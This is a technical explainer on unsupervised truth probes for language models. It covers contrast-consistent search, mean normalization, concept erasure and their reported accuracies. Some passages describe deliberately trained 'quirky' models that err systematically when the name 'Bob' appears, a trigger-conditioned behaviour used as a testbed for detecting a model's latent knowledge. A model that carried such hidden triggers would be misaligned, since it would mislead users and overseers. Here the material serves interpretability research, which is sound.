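# How contrast-pair construction and normalization shape unsupervised truth probes

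## What an unsupervised truth probe is and which choices it requires

An unsupervised truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal numbers to judge whether a statement is true. Researchers train it without labels for which statements are true. They attach two opposite answers to each question, run the language model on both versions, and search for a regular pattern in how the internal numbers differ. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the approach in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their probes were somewhat more accurate, on average, than the models' own answers.

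The outcome depends heavily on decisions made before training, such as how to word the text around the question and which word to read the numbers at. Some of these decisions affect only the probe's accuracy, while others change what it detects, so that it sorts texts by their sentiment, for example, or by an opinion that a character in the text voices.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and processes them through a series of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes one vector per token, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors to the next layer. The vector at one token and one layer is called an activation (many papers write "hidden state"). In most current language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an activation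 in the middle of a sentence cannot reflect later words. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) therefore describes each layer as updating a summary of the text so far, and reads that summary at the last token, where the sentence is complete.

A probe is a separate classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from a language model's activations without changing the model. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) lists syntactic structure, factual knowledge and sentiment among the properties that probes have recovered. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights define a direction in activation space, and a text's score is its position along that direction. Researchers usually find the weights through supervised training. They collect activations for statements that people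 have labeled true or false, then adjust the weights until the scores match the labels.

### Why train without labels

A supervised probe requires labels that can be trusted. Burns and colleagues worried that human judgement is unreliable in the cases where a probe would be most useful. A model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and a model trained to write text that people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. A supervised probe trained on labels from the same people would learn their mistakes too.

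*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes a task of deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs, while a language model adapted to the task without outside labels was right on 80%, as good as with correct labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels was less accurate.

Labels also pose a conceptual difficulty. They record what people believe, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows.

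Nobody can measure an unsupervised probe's accuracy on questions whose answers are unknown. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that a method may fail on such questions without anyone noticing. The accuracy figures in this literature come from questions with known answers, which stand in for questions without them.

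### One contrast pair

Without labels, the training signal has to come from logic. A clear yes-no question cannot have both Yes and No as its correct answer, so researchers answer every question both ways. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts form a contrast pair, and the final word of each is called the appended answer. One text is true and the other false, but the person who builds the pair need not know which. By contrast, Vicidomini uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and notes that writing them requires knowing the fact.

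Any two mutually exclusive answers will work. For film reviews, researchers append "positive" and "negative". They also put each review into a prompt template, which asks for the sentiment in the same words every time.

Researchers then run the language model on both texts and record an activation for each, normally at the last token in a chosen layer. The activation is $\phi(x^+)$ for the text that ends in Yes and $\phi(x^-)$ for the text that ends in No. These vectors differ because the texts differ in their final word and in their truth. To remove the effect of the word, researchers subtract from each activation the average over all texts with the same appended answer. This step, called mean normalization, produces $\tilde\phi(x^+)$ and $\tilde\phi(x^-)$. Canavan and colleagues still used this procedure in 2026, on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

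Subtracting one of these vectors from the other gives the contrast difference,

$$d = \tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-).$$

Taking the difference largely cancels what the two texts share, such as the mention of cats. The remainder should depend on which text is true. It runs from the false text to the true one for "Are cats mammals?", where Yes is correct, and from the true text to the false one for "Are cats reptiles?", where No is correct. If the activations encode truth along some direction, the contrast differences should therefore fall on opposite sides of zero along that direction, depending on the correct answer.

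### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, trains a probe that gives each text a probability of being true:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of weights, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make a loss as small as possible, averaged over all contrast pairs. One part of it is the consistency loss,

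$$L_{\text{cons}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2,$$

which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text satisfies this perfectly and is useless. Burns and colleagues therefore add a confidence loss,

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2,$$

which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. It fails alone too, since an output of 0 for every text would bring it to zero.

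Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The probabilities sum to 1.1, which is 0.1 too high, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. The total would be 0.25 if both outputs were 0.5, and 1 if both were 0.

The probe now offers two estimates that Yes is correct, $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, and CCS averages them:

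$$\tilde p(q) = \tfrac12\big[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\big]$$

For the cats this gives 0.85. Anything above 0.5 counts as a Yes.

The confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so a probe restricted to a constant output does best at 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the minimum over $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) adopts this symmetric version.

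No term in these formulas represents truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if a probe can be any function, then for every yes-or-no property of the questions there is a probe that has a CCS loss of zero and sorts the questions by that property. For example, a probe could output 1 for the Yes text and 0 for the No text when the question is about animals, and the reverse when it is not. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, and the averaged prediction is Yes for exactly the animal questions. A property like this, which both texts of a pair share, is a question-level feature.

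The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. In practice, the probe that training produces depends on the activations, and therefore on the texts that produced them.

### The top-component method and the supervised ceiling

The top-component method, CRC-TPC in the papers, does without a trained loss. It applies principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions along which data vary most, to the contrast differences and keeps the top direction:

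$$w^* = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \operatorname{Var}\big(w^\top d\big)$$

The sign of $w^{*\top} d$ determines which of two groups each pair goes into. This works if truth is the most salient feature, meaning that it accounts for more of the variance of the contrast differences than any other feature.

CCS is closer to this than its formulas suggest. Schouten and Bloem, crediting earlier work by Belrose and colleagues, expand the variance of a difference as

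$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A, B).$$

Let $A$ and $B$ be the positions of the two texts of a pair along some direction. The squared difference $(A-B)^2$ is large when the texts lie far from the middle, which resembles confidence, and on opposite sides of it, which resembles consistency. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on film reviews with only the confidence loss of CCS. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. Two random directions in such a large space would have a similarity near zero. The confidence loss thus pulls CCS towards directions of high variance, whether or not they represent truth.

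Low accuracy from either method is ambiguous, because the activations may not contain the answer. Researchers therefore also train a logistic regression probe with the correct labels on the concatenated activations of both texts. Its accuracy is the supervised ceiling. Farquhar and colleagues found a clear example with T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model, on a topic classification task. The unsupervised methods stayed around chance while logistic regression solved the task, so the activations did encode the answer linearly and the unsupervised methods failed to find it. Ceilings from different papers are not quite comparable, because Burns and colleagues measured theirs on new questions and Farquhar and colleagues measured theirs on the training questions, which tends to raise accuracy.

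### Which side is true

Neither unsupervised method determines which of its two groups contains the questions whose answer is Yes. Replacing every probability $p$ by $1 - p$ flips every prediction but leaves the consistency loss and the symmetric confidence loss unchanged. The top component has the same ambiguity, since $w$ and $-w$ give the same variance. Vicidomini proves, for a close relative of this method, that swapping the two texts in any of the pairs does not change the direction. A swap turns $d$ into $-d$, but the direction depends on the differences only through the sum of the products $d\,d^\top$, where the two minus signs cancel. Unlabelled pairs therefore cannot fix the direction's sign, however many are used.

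Deciding which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements requires further information. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a majority vote over labelled examples. Burns and colleagues sketch a way to avoid labels, which is to join two statements from opposite groups with "and" and check which group the compound falls into. One of the two statements is false, so the compound is false, and its group must be the false one. They present this as possible in principle, provided the model can handle conjunctions. For their own evaluations, they score both labellings against the correct answers and report the better score. Canavan and colleagues likewise pick the sign that gives the higher AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one.

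Under this convention, accuracy cannot fall below 50%, because if one labelling is right on a share $a$ of the questions, the other is right on $1 - a$, and the larger value is reported. Random guessing would average about 52% on 400 test questions, the usual size in the 2022 experiments. Schouten and Bloem report accuracies as low as 45%, which would have been 55% under the better-of-two rule, so comparing near-chance figures across papers requires some care.

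### The choices before training

A researcher has to settle six things before either method can run, and each can go wrong.

- The prompt template may contain wording that shifts the accuracy for no good reason, or a stated opinion that the probe then detects in place of truth.
- If the two texts are a sentence and its negation, with no appended Yes or No, the activations also register the word "not", and the probe may pick up on that.
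- A mix of questions in which one answer is usually correct can make CCS fail, according to *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, whereas the 2022 experiments all used balanced sets.
- Normalization with a single average per appended answer leaves behind any effect that varies from question to question.
- At the token of the appended answer and at the full stop after it, different features may be the most salient, so the same method can find truth at one and miss it at the other.
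- An early layer may come before the model has computed anything about truth, while the last layer may be geared to predicting the next word.

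## The original 2022 recipe and its results

Burns and colleagues used ten public datasets and six released language models, and copied most of their templates from a collection that Sanh, Webson and colleagues had compiled for *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They read the hidden state of the last token in the last layer "for simplicity".

| Dataset | Task | Templates | Appended answers |
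|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | sentiment of a film review | 13 | mostly negative / positive |
| Amazon | sentiment of a product review | 11 | negative / positive, No / Yes and others |
| BoolQ | yes-no question about a passage | 10 | No / Yes or False / True |
| RTE | whether one text implies another | 11 | fixed words such as yes / no |
| QNLI | whether a paragraph answers a question | 5 | yes / no |
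| AG News | topic of a news article | 8 | choice 1 / choice 2 |
| DBpedia | category of an encyclopedia entry | 8 | choice 1 / choice 2 |
| Story Cloze | ending of a short story | 9 | choice 1 / choice 2 in at least three templates |
| COPA | cause or effect of an event | 10 | mostly whole sentences |
| PIQA | how to do a practical task | 11 | mostly whole sentences |

The paper's main text gives 8 to 13 templates per dataset, but the appendix lists only five for QNLI. The total across all datasets is 96.

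Of the six models, only GPT-J predicts each token from the ones before it, as current chatbots do. RoBERTa and DeBERTa read a text in both directions at once. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. UnifiedQA is T5 with further training on question answering. Sanh and colleagues trained T0 on their own templates. Burns and colleagues left T0 out of their averages because its training had covered nine of the ten datasets.

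Burns et al. sampled 1,000 questions from each dataset (COPA has only 500), with each answer correct equally often. They trained CCS on 60% of the questions, without labels, and tested it on the other 40%. They trained one probe per dataset, using all the templates together. They repeated the training ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, which requires no labels.

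### Three forms of answer

How much the two texts of a contrast pair differ depends on the form of the answer.

Half of the datasets use the same two answer words in every contrast pair. With film reviews, one text ends in "negative" and the other in "positive". The activations of the two texts differ because the words themselves differ, which has roughly the same effect in every pair, and because only one word fits the review. One drawback is that "positive" is correct exactly when the review is favourable, so high accuracy on film reviews cannot show whether a probe detects truth or sentiment.

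Position labels avoid this. For the two topic datasets, Burns and colleagues wrote templates that offer two options and end in "choice 1" or "choice 2". An article headed "Wall St. Bears Claw Back Into the Black" might come with the options "Sports" and "Business". They drew the wrong option at random from the other topics and put the two options in random order. The two texts in a pair then differ only in the final digit, and the correct choice for a business article is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so a probe that detected only the topic would perform at chance. However, the language model must also use the earlier text to identify which option the digit stands for and carry the result to the last token.

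In COPA and PIQA, the answer is usually a whole sentence. One COPA question is about the cause of "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the two texts end in "The sun was rising" and "The grass was cut". In PIQA, the two texts can differ far from the end. One example on the dataset's Hugging Face page is about how to prepare a cage for guinea pigs. Both solutions are 34 words long and end in "a food dish". They differ only in the middle, where the bedding is ripped paper strips in one and ripped jeans material in the other.

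When the answers are whole sentences, mean normalization has no constant word to remove. In COPA the answers change with every question, so the average over the first options is much like the average over the second options. Subtracting these averages barely changes the contrast difference, which still reflects what the two answers describe, such as a sunrise and cut grass, as well as which one is true. The averages can capture position, though, because many templates list both options before the answer, and one text always repeats the first option while the other repeats the second.

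Some datasets mix these forms. Seven of the eleven PIQA templates in Sanh and colleagues' collection end in a solution, two in Yes or No, and two in a label such as "Solution 1".

### One pair of averages per template

Fixed answer words also differ between templates. In the collection's nine Amazon templates, the correct answer for a favourable review is "Positive" in some, "Yes" when the question is whether the review is positive, "No" when the question is whether it is negative, and "increase" when the question is how the review would affect the chances of buying the product.

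Suppose a researcher pooled these templates and subtracted a single average from all the texts that call a review favourable. If the answer word in template $t$ shifts the activation by $a_t$, the pooled average contains the mean shift $\bar a$, and every text keeps a remainder of $a_t - \bar a$. The probe could then pick up on which word the text ends in. Burns and colleagues therefore normalized each template separately:

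$$\tilde\phi(x_{i,t}^+) = \phi(x_{i,t}^+) - \mu_t^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_{i,t}^-) = \phi(x_{i,t}^-) - \mu_t^-$$

Here $i$ numbers the questions, and $\mu_t^+$ and $\mu_t^-$ are the averages over the two sets of texts that template $t$ produces.

CCS also rescales the activations. In an earlier version of the paper, it divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and a footnote describes subtracting the mean as necessary for CCS "to work at all" and rescaling as less essential. In the later version, it divides by a single number based on the average length of the vectors. According to *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of faults in the released code, however, rescaling matters a lot when training includes even a slight penalty on large weights.

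Two other entries in the list affect how to read the results. The code computed the averages before splitting the questions into training and test sets, so the averages used the test texts, though not their labels. For GPT-J, one release of the code added a space and an end-of-sequence marker after the answer. If the experiments used that setting, the last token was the marker, not the answer.

### Accuracy

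The natural comparison is with the language model's own zero-shot answers, meaning that the prompt contains no worked examples. The model's answer is whichever of the two options it gives the higher probability. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so Burns and colleagues also calibrated the answers by moving the threshold until each was chosen half the time, which suits balanced datasets. RoBERTa and DeBERTa do not readily produce answers this way, so both first received extra training in judging whether one text implies another.

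The table gives accuracy in percent. The number in brackets is the standard deviation of accuracy across a dataset's templates, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top-component method | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 (5.7) | 64.3 (6.2) | 62.1 (4.1) | 65.7 (4.9) | 79.8 (2.5) |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 (8.2) | 76.3 (6.0) | 78.5 (3.8) | 77.0 (4.9) | 86.1 (2.2) |
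| GPT-J | 53.2 (5.2) | 56.0 (5.2) | 61.7 (2.5) | 60.8 (3.2) | 78.1 (2.3) |
| T5 | 55.4 (5.7) | 58.8 (6.1) | 71.5 (3.0) | 68.3 (4.6) | 84.6 (3.1) |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 (9.6) | 80.4 (7.1) | 82.1 (2.7) | 78.8 (3.0) | 89.8 (1.9) |
| Mean of these five | 62.8 (6.9) | 67.2 (6.1) | 71.2 (3.2) | 70.1 (4.1) | 83.7 (2.4) |
| T0 | 87.9 (4.8) | 90.5 (2.7) | 77.6 (3.3) | 65.3 (6.8) | 90.5 (2.1) |

CCS beat the calibrated answers by 4 points on average, 71.2% against 67.2%. Most of that lead comes from T5, where CCS was ahead by 12.7 points. Its lead over the other four models averages just under 2 points, and on RoBERTa it did worse than the model's own answers. The overall lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were sampled, since the standard error of each average is at most 0.8 points. But that calculation treats the models, datasets and templates as fixed, and a different set of models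 could have produced a different lead.

The supervised ceiling was 12.5 points above CCS, so the activations contained a good deal of information about the correct answers that CCS did not extract.

Chance is a poor baseline for these figures. For *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Roger reran the experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets, partly because of the better-of-two scoring rule. Burns replied in a comment on Roger's post that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors fivefold, and doubted that random probes would do so well with most models and datasets.

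Roger also found that CCS probes are often inconsistent on new questions, scoring both texts of a pair as true or both as false. On some test sets the loss was above 0.2, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. High accuracy doesn't show that a probe has learned the consistency that CCS trains for, because an inconsistent probe can still classify a pair correctly. If a probe gives 0.95 to the Yes text and 0.7 to the No text, its loss is 0.91, but the averaged prediction is (0.95 + (1 − 0.7)) / 2 = 0.625, which counts as a Yes.

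Later users of the recipe had mixed results. Wen and colleagues kept the original training settings and reached 67% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 63% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca (comparisons of chatbot replies), even after picking the best layer for each. Their own unsupervised method reached 77%, 91% and 68%. Schouten and Bloem trained probes from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets and found that CCS did not reliably find a good solution on all of them. The research group EleutherAI describes the effectiveness of CCS as highly variable across runs, datasets and models.

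### The small spread across templates

CCS accuracy varied about half as much between templates as the accuracy of the language model's calibrated answers (3.2 points versus 6.1). Burns and colleagues interpret this as lower sensitivity to prompts. But each probe was trained on every template for its dataset, so the test used new questions but no new templates. Training on this mixture favours a direction that works reasonably well for all the templates in it, whereas the language model's own answers had no comparable training behind them.

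The templates are also similar to one another. Eight of the eleven film-review templates in the 2021 collection end in "negative" or "positive", and several are near-paraphrases, such as "What is the sentiment expressed in this text?" and "What sentiment does the writer express for the movie?" Three of the eight AG News templates are identical to three others except that they lack the opening words "Consider the following example". A small spread across such a set is therefore weak evidence about how a template containing an irrelevant word or somebody's opinion would affect the results.

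A better test would train on some templates and evaluate on others. Burns and colleagues came close in a 2022 experiment on how many contrast pairs CCS needs. They trained it on a single template per dataset and tested it on all the templates. It often did well with few pairs, and sometimes with only one, though the results varied widely between datasets. They chose the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which requires labels to identify.

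In a harsher test of wording, each question came after seven others with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The calibrated accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prefix did little harm to the other models' answers and even improved GPT-J's, so those models provided a weaker test of CCS's robustness. On DeBERTa, CCS itself lost 3 points. A prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so UnifiedQA's drop may have come from the unusual input rather than from imitating false answers.

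A probe whose accuracy doesn't vary across prompt templates could still be detecting something other than truth, because two templates can give the same accuracy through different features. Farquhar and colleagues later found that the prompt influences which feature unsupervised methods discover, and they see no principled reason to prefer one prompt over another.

### Transfer between datasets

A probe could succeed on a single dataset by exploiting a quirk of that dataset. To check for this, Burns and colleagues tested the probes trained on each dataset on every other dataset, including those with different answer forms. For example, a probe trained on reviews that end in "positive" might be tested on encyclopedia entries that end in "choice 1". Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy in this test, 0.6 points more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns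 and colleagues suspect that easy tasks like classifying Amazon reviews separate correct from incorrect answers especially clearly. A single probe trained on all ten datasets reached 71.5%, about the same as separate probes.

This is the paper's best evidence that CCS can find something more general than sentiment. A direction that encoded only whether a review is favourable would not help decide between "choice 1" and "choice 2" for an encyclopedia entry.

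The test was easier than it may sound, because Burns and colleagues normalized each dataset separately. When they applied a probe trained on reviews to encyclopedia entries, they first subtracted the averages of the encyclopedia texts, which removed the typical effect of "choice 1". They reused only the probe's weights and constant. Using such a probe on a new kind of question therefore requires a batch of those questions, each answered both ways, to compute the averages.

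The better-of-two rule also makes transfer tests easier to pass, since a direction would succeed even if it pointed towards true statements in one dataset and false ones in another.

Successful transfer also doesn't establish that one particular direction is the model's representation of truth. Roger trained CCS 20 times, requiring each new direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly. For UnifiedQA, the first probe reached 92% and the second 91%. Burns answered that the paper had never claimed a unique direction, and that the more interesting question was whether the 20 probes sort statements into the same two groups. If they do, which probe a researcher finds matters little for answering questions.

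## What subtracting the average removes and what it leaves

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) describe the appended answer as the most salient feature of the contrast differences. A probe trained on raw activations is therefore likely to detect which word a text ends in. Mean normalization is supposed to prevent this. With a single prompt template, it subtracts one average, $\mu^+$, from the activations of all the Yes texts and another, $\mu^-$, from those of all the No texts.

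### A worked example

Suppose each of a language model's activations consists of only two numbers. The first is 3 if the appended answer is Yes and −3 if it is No. The second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false. Let $y$ be 1 if the correct answer to a question is Yes and −1 if it is No. The Yes text then has the activation $(3, y)$ and the No text has $(-3, -y)$. Suppose there are four questions, and the correct answer is Yes for two and No for the other two.

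| Correct answer | Yes text | No text | Yes text, normalized | No text, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (two questions) | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| No (two questions) | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

Before normalization, a CCS probe with a weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the second gives every Yes text a probability of $\sigma(3) \approx 0.953$ and every No text 0.047. The two probabilities add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero, and the confidence loss is only 0.047² ≈ 0.002. The probe answers Yes to all four questions and gets two right.

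A probe that instead puts a weight of 1 on the second number gives true texts 0.731 and false texts 0.269. It answers every question correctly, but its loss is 0.072, more than thirty times the other probe's. A weight of 3 would match the other probe's loss, so the loss function doesn't rule out a probe that uses the second number. But training starts from small weights, and a given change in weight has three times as much effect when applied to the first number as to the second.

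The average Yes text is (3, 0) and the average No text is (−3, 0). Subtracting each average from the texts in its group leaves $(0, y)$ and $(0, -y)$. The probe that reads the first number now outputs 0.5 for everything and has a loss of 0.25, while the truth probe works as before. The averages contain no information about truth here only because half of the correct answers are Yes.

### What a linear probe can still detect

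For any weights $\theta$, the averages of $\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ over all questions are both zero. So no linear score can be higher, on average, for texts that end in Yes than for texts that end in No.

Linear probes can fail to find a feature when the average activations are the same with and without it. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger made the averages for true and false text equal by removing the single direction between them from the activations. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50%.

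But subtracting the average doesn't always stop a classifier from identifying the appended answer. In the comments on the post, Roger mentions datasets where a classifier still beats chance after such a step, because outliers can pull an average away from where most of the data lie. Suppose that along some direction four Yes texts are at 1, 1, 1 and −3, and their No counterparts are at −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are already zero, so subtracting them changes nothing, and a threshold at zero identifies the appended answer in six of the eight texts.

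A problem that is probably more common is that the appended answer affects some questions differently from others. Suppose the first number in the example is 4 for the Yes text and −4 for the No text of questions about films, and 2 and −2 for all other questions, with equally many of each. The averages are still 3 and −3. After subtraction, the first number is 1 for the Yes text and −1 for the No text of a film question, and the reverse for other questions. A probe that uses this number outputs Yes for every film question and No for every other question, and has the same CCS loss as a truth probe with the same weight.

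Laurito and colleagues derive the general form of this remainder. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be what the appended answer contributes to the contrast difference in two equally large groups of questions. Normalization subtracts the mean of the two, which leaves

$$\Delta_1 - \tfrac12(\Delta_1+\Delta_2) = \tfrac12(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)$$

in the first group and the negative of this in the second. In the film example, the contributions are 8 and 4, so the remainders are 2 and −2. A question-level feature that merely adds the same vector to both texts of a pair causes no such problem, because it cancels in the contrast difference. It has to change the effect of the appended answer. Farquhar and colleagues accordingly describe the appended answer as only "partly removed" by normalization, and their experiments with inserted words and opinions produced probes that detect what survives.

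### Subtraction as concept erasure

Concept erasure is the general name for methods that alter activations so that a classifier can no longer detect a chosen property. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, replaced mean normalization with one such method, LEACE, for both CCS and the top-component method. LEACE makes a property undetectable to linear classifiers while changing the activations as little as possible. EleutherAI gives this formula for cases where the value of the property is known for every text:

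$$X' = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z])$$

Here $X$ is the activation, $Z$ is the property, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is their covariance, and $\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}$ is the inverse of the variance of $Z$ (or a generalized inverse if $Z$ has several components).

Let $Z$ be 1 for texts that end in Yes and 0 for texts that end in No. There are equally many of each, so $\mathbb{E}[Z] = \tfrac12$, $\Sigma_{ZZ} = \tfrac14$ and $\Sigma_{XZ} = \tfrac14(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$. For a Yes text, the formula becomes

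$$X' = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+ + \tfrac12(\mu^+ + \mu^-),$$

and for a No text it is the same with $\phi(x^-) - \mu^-$. This is mean normalization plus a constant, which is the same for every text and cancels in the contrast difference. The 2022 recipe was therefore already a form of concept erasure.

Standard LEACE applies one fixed transformation to all activations, regardless of the value of $Z$ for each text. In the film example, this would remove the first number completely, including the remainders of 1 and −1. It would not help if the remainders lay along another direction.

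In VINC-S, a 2023 follow-up to CCS, EleutherAI used LEACE to erase information about which text of the pair an activation came from and which paraphrase of the question it used. Erasing these as two separate labels with the formula above would remove the average effect of each, but not the effects specific to each combination. For example, if the answer word is "Yes" in one paraphrase and "increase" in another, part of that difference would remain. Burns and colleagues normalized every prompt template separately, which corresponds to giving every combination its own label and removes this part too. EleutherAI's post doesn't compare results with and without erasure, so how much erasure contributed is unknown.

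### Why the top-component method can do without it

Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average from its data. The average of the raw contrast differences is $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, which is exactly what mean normalization would have taken out. In the worked example, the raw differences are $(6, 2y)$. The first number is large but constant, so its variance is zero, whereas the variance of the second is 4. The top component is therefore truth, whether or not the researcher has normalized first. (A program that skipped the centring would pick the first number, since its mean square is 36.)

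Mean normalization is thus essential for CCS but redundant for the top-component method, provided that both texts of each pair are scaled equally. The variance decomposition from the first section explains the difference once it is written out in full. If $A$ and $B$ are the positions of the two texts along some direction,

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A^2]+\mathbb{E}[B^2]}_{\text{confidence}}\;\underbrace{-\,2\,\mathbb{E}[AB]}_{\text{consistency}}\;\underbrace{-\,(\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B])^2}_{\text{normalization}}.$$

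The third term is a penalty for any difference between the group averages. Applied to the worked example, the formula gives these values:

| Direction | Confidence | Consistency | Normalization | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended answer, raw | 18 | 18 | −36 | 0 |
| Appended answer, normalized | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth, raw or normalized | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The appended answer scores far higher than truth on the first two terms, but the third cancels this advantage completely. CCS rewards something like the first two terms but has no counterpart to the third, so researchers have to make the averages equal beforehand.

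### Do the contrast pairs do most of the work?

The AI researcher Scott Emmons argued in 2023 that CCS succeeds more because of its contrast pairs than because of its loss function. In Farquhar and colleagues' summary of the argument, standard unsupervised methods applied to the same pairs are 97 to 98% as effective as CCS. Emmons took these percentages from an earlier version of the 2022 results, in which average accuracy was 69.2% for the top-component method, 69.8% for a related clustering method, and 71.2% for CCS. In the current version, used in the accuracy table in the previous section, the two methods' averages are 70.1% and 70.2%, which raises the ratios to about 98.5%.

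Mallen and Belrose found a similar tie in a harder test. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when it was "Alice". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". CCS and the top-component method both averaged an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.70 for logistic regression on the same contrast pairs.

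The top-component method does not always match CCS. On T0, it was about 12 points behind. Schouten and Bloem compared the two methods on nine datasets with Llama 2. At the token of the appended answer, the top-component method was within 4 points of the median CCS run on eight of them. At the full stop after the answer, it dropped to near chance on three datasets where CCS was above 90%, including Amazon reviews (53% versus 93%).

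Farquhar and colleagues also argue for Emmons's view on the grounds that CCS and the top-component method make similar predictions. Two methods that are each right on 80% of questions, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. Farquhar and colleagues found higher agreement than this kind of calculation predicts in every case they examined. They infer that the consistency condition has little effect, since principal component analysis "ignores it entirely". But the decomposition includes a consistency term, so the agreement could also mean that both methods benefit from consistency.

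Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one of the two CCS loss terms on five datasets where CCS works well. With only the confidence loss, average accuracies were 81% to 100%, never more than 6 points below full CCS. With only the consistency loss, they were 60% to 70%. One reason for the lower accuracy is that consistency is easy to achieve along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, because every probability is then close to 0.5 and any two of them add up to about one.

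EleutherAI gave the terms adjustable weights and tested them on the Alice and Bob models. Averaged over all layers, the best settings used the variance term without the consistency term and gave an AUROC of 0.648. Equal weights on both, which amounts to the top-component method, gave 0.611. EleutherAI describes all the effects as small, but they are in the same direction as the results of Schouten and Bloem. Once the contrast pairs are built and the average is subtracted, looking for high variance seems to achieve most of what CCS does, at least where truth is salient.

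### Untrained probes

If most of a probe's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and the subtraction, even an untrained probe should perform better than chance. This would explain why Roger's random probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets.

In the worked example, a random direction $(a, b)$ gives a normalized pair a score of $2by$, which classifies every question correctly once the sign is chosen. On the raw activations, the score is $6a + 2by$, and the constant $6a$ is usually larger in magnitude than $2by$. So only about one random direction in five classifies every question correctly, and the others give the same answer to every question. Subtraction alone raises the average accuracy of random probes from 60% to 100%.

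Real contrast differences also vary for many reasons unrelated to truth. Suppose that truth accounts for a share $s$ of their variance, and that the rest is random noise spread evenly over many directions. The average accuracy of a random direction, after choosing the better sign, is then

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}.$$

This is 53% if truth makes up 1% of the variance, 60% if it makes up 10%, and 75% if it makes up 50%. Under these simple assumptions, Roger's figure would mean that truth made up about half of the variance.

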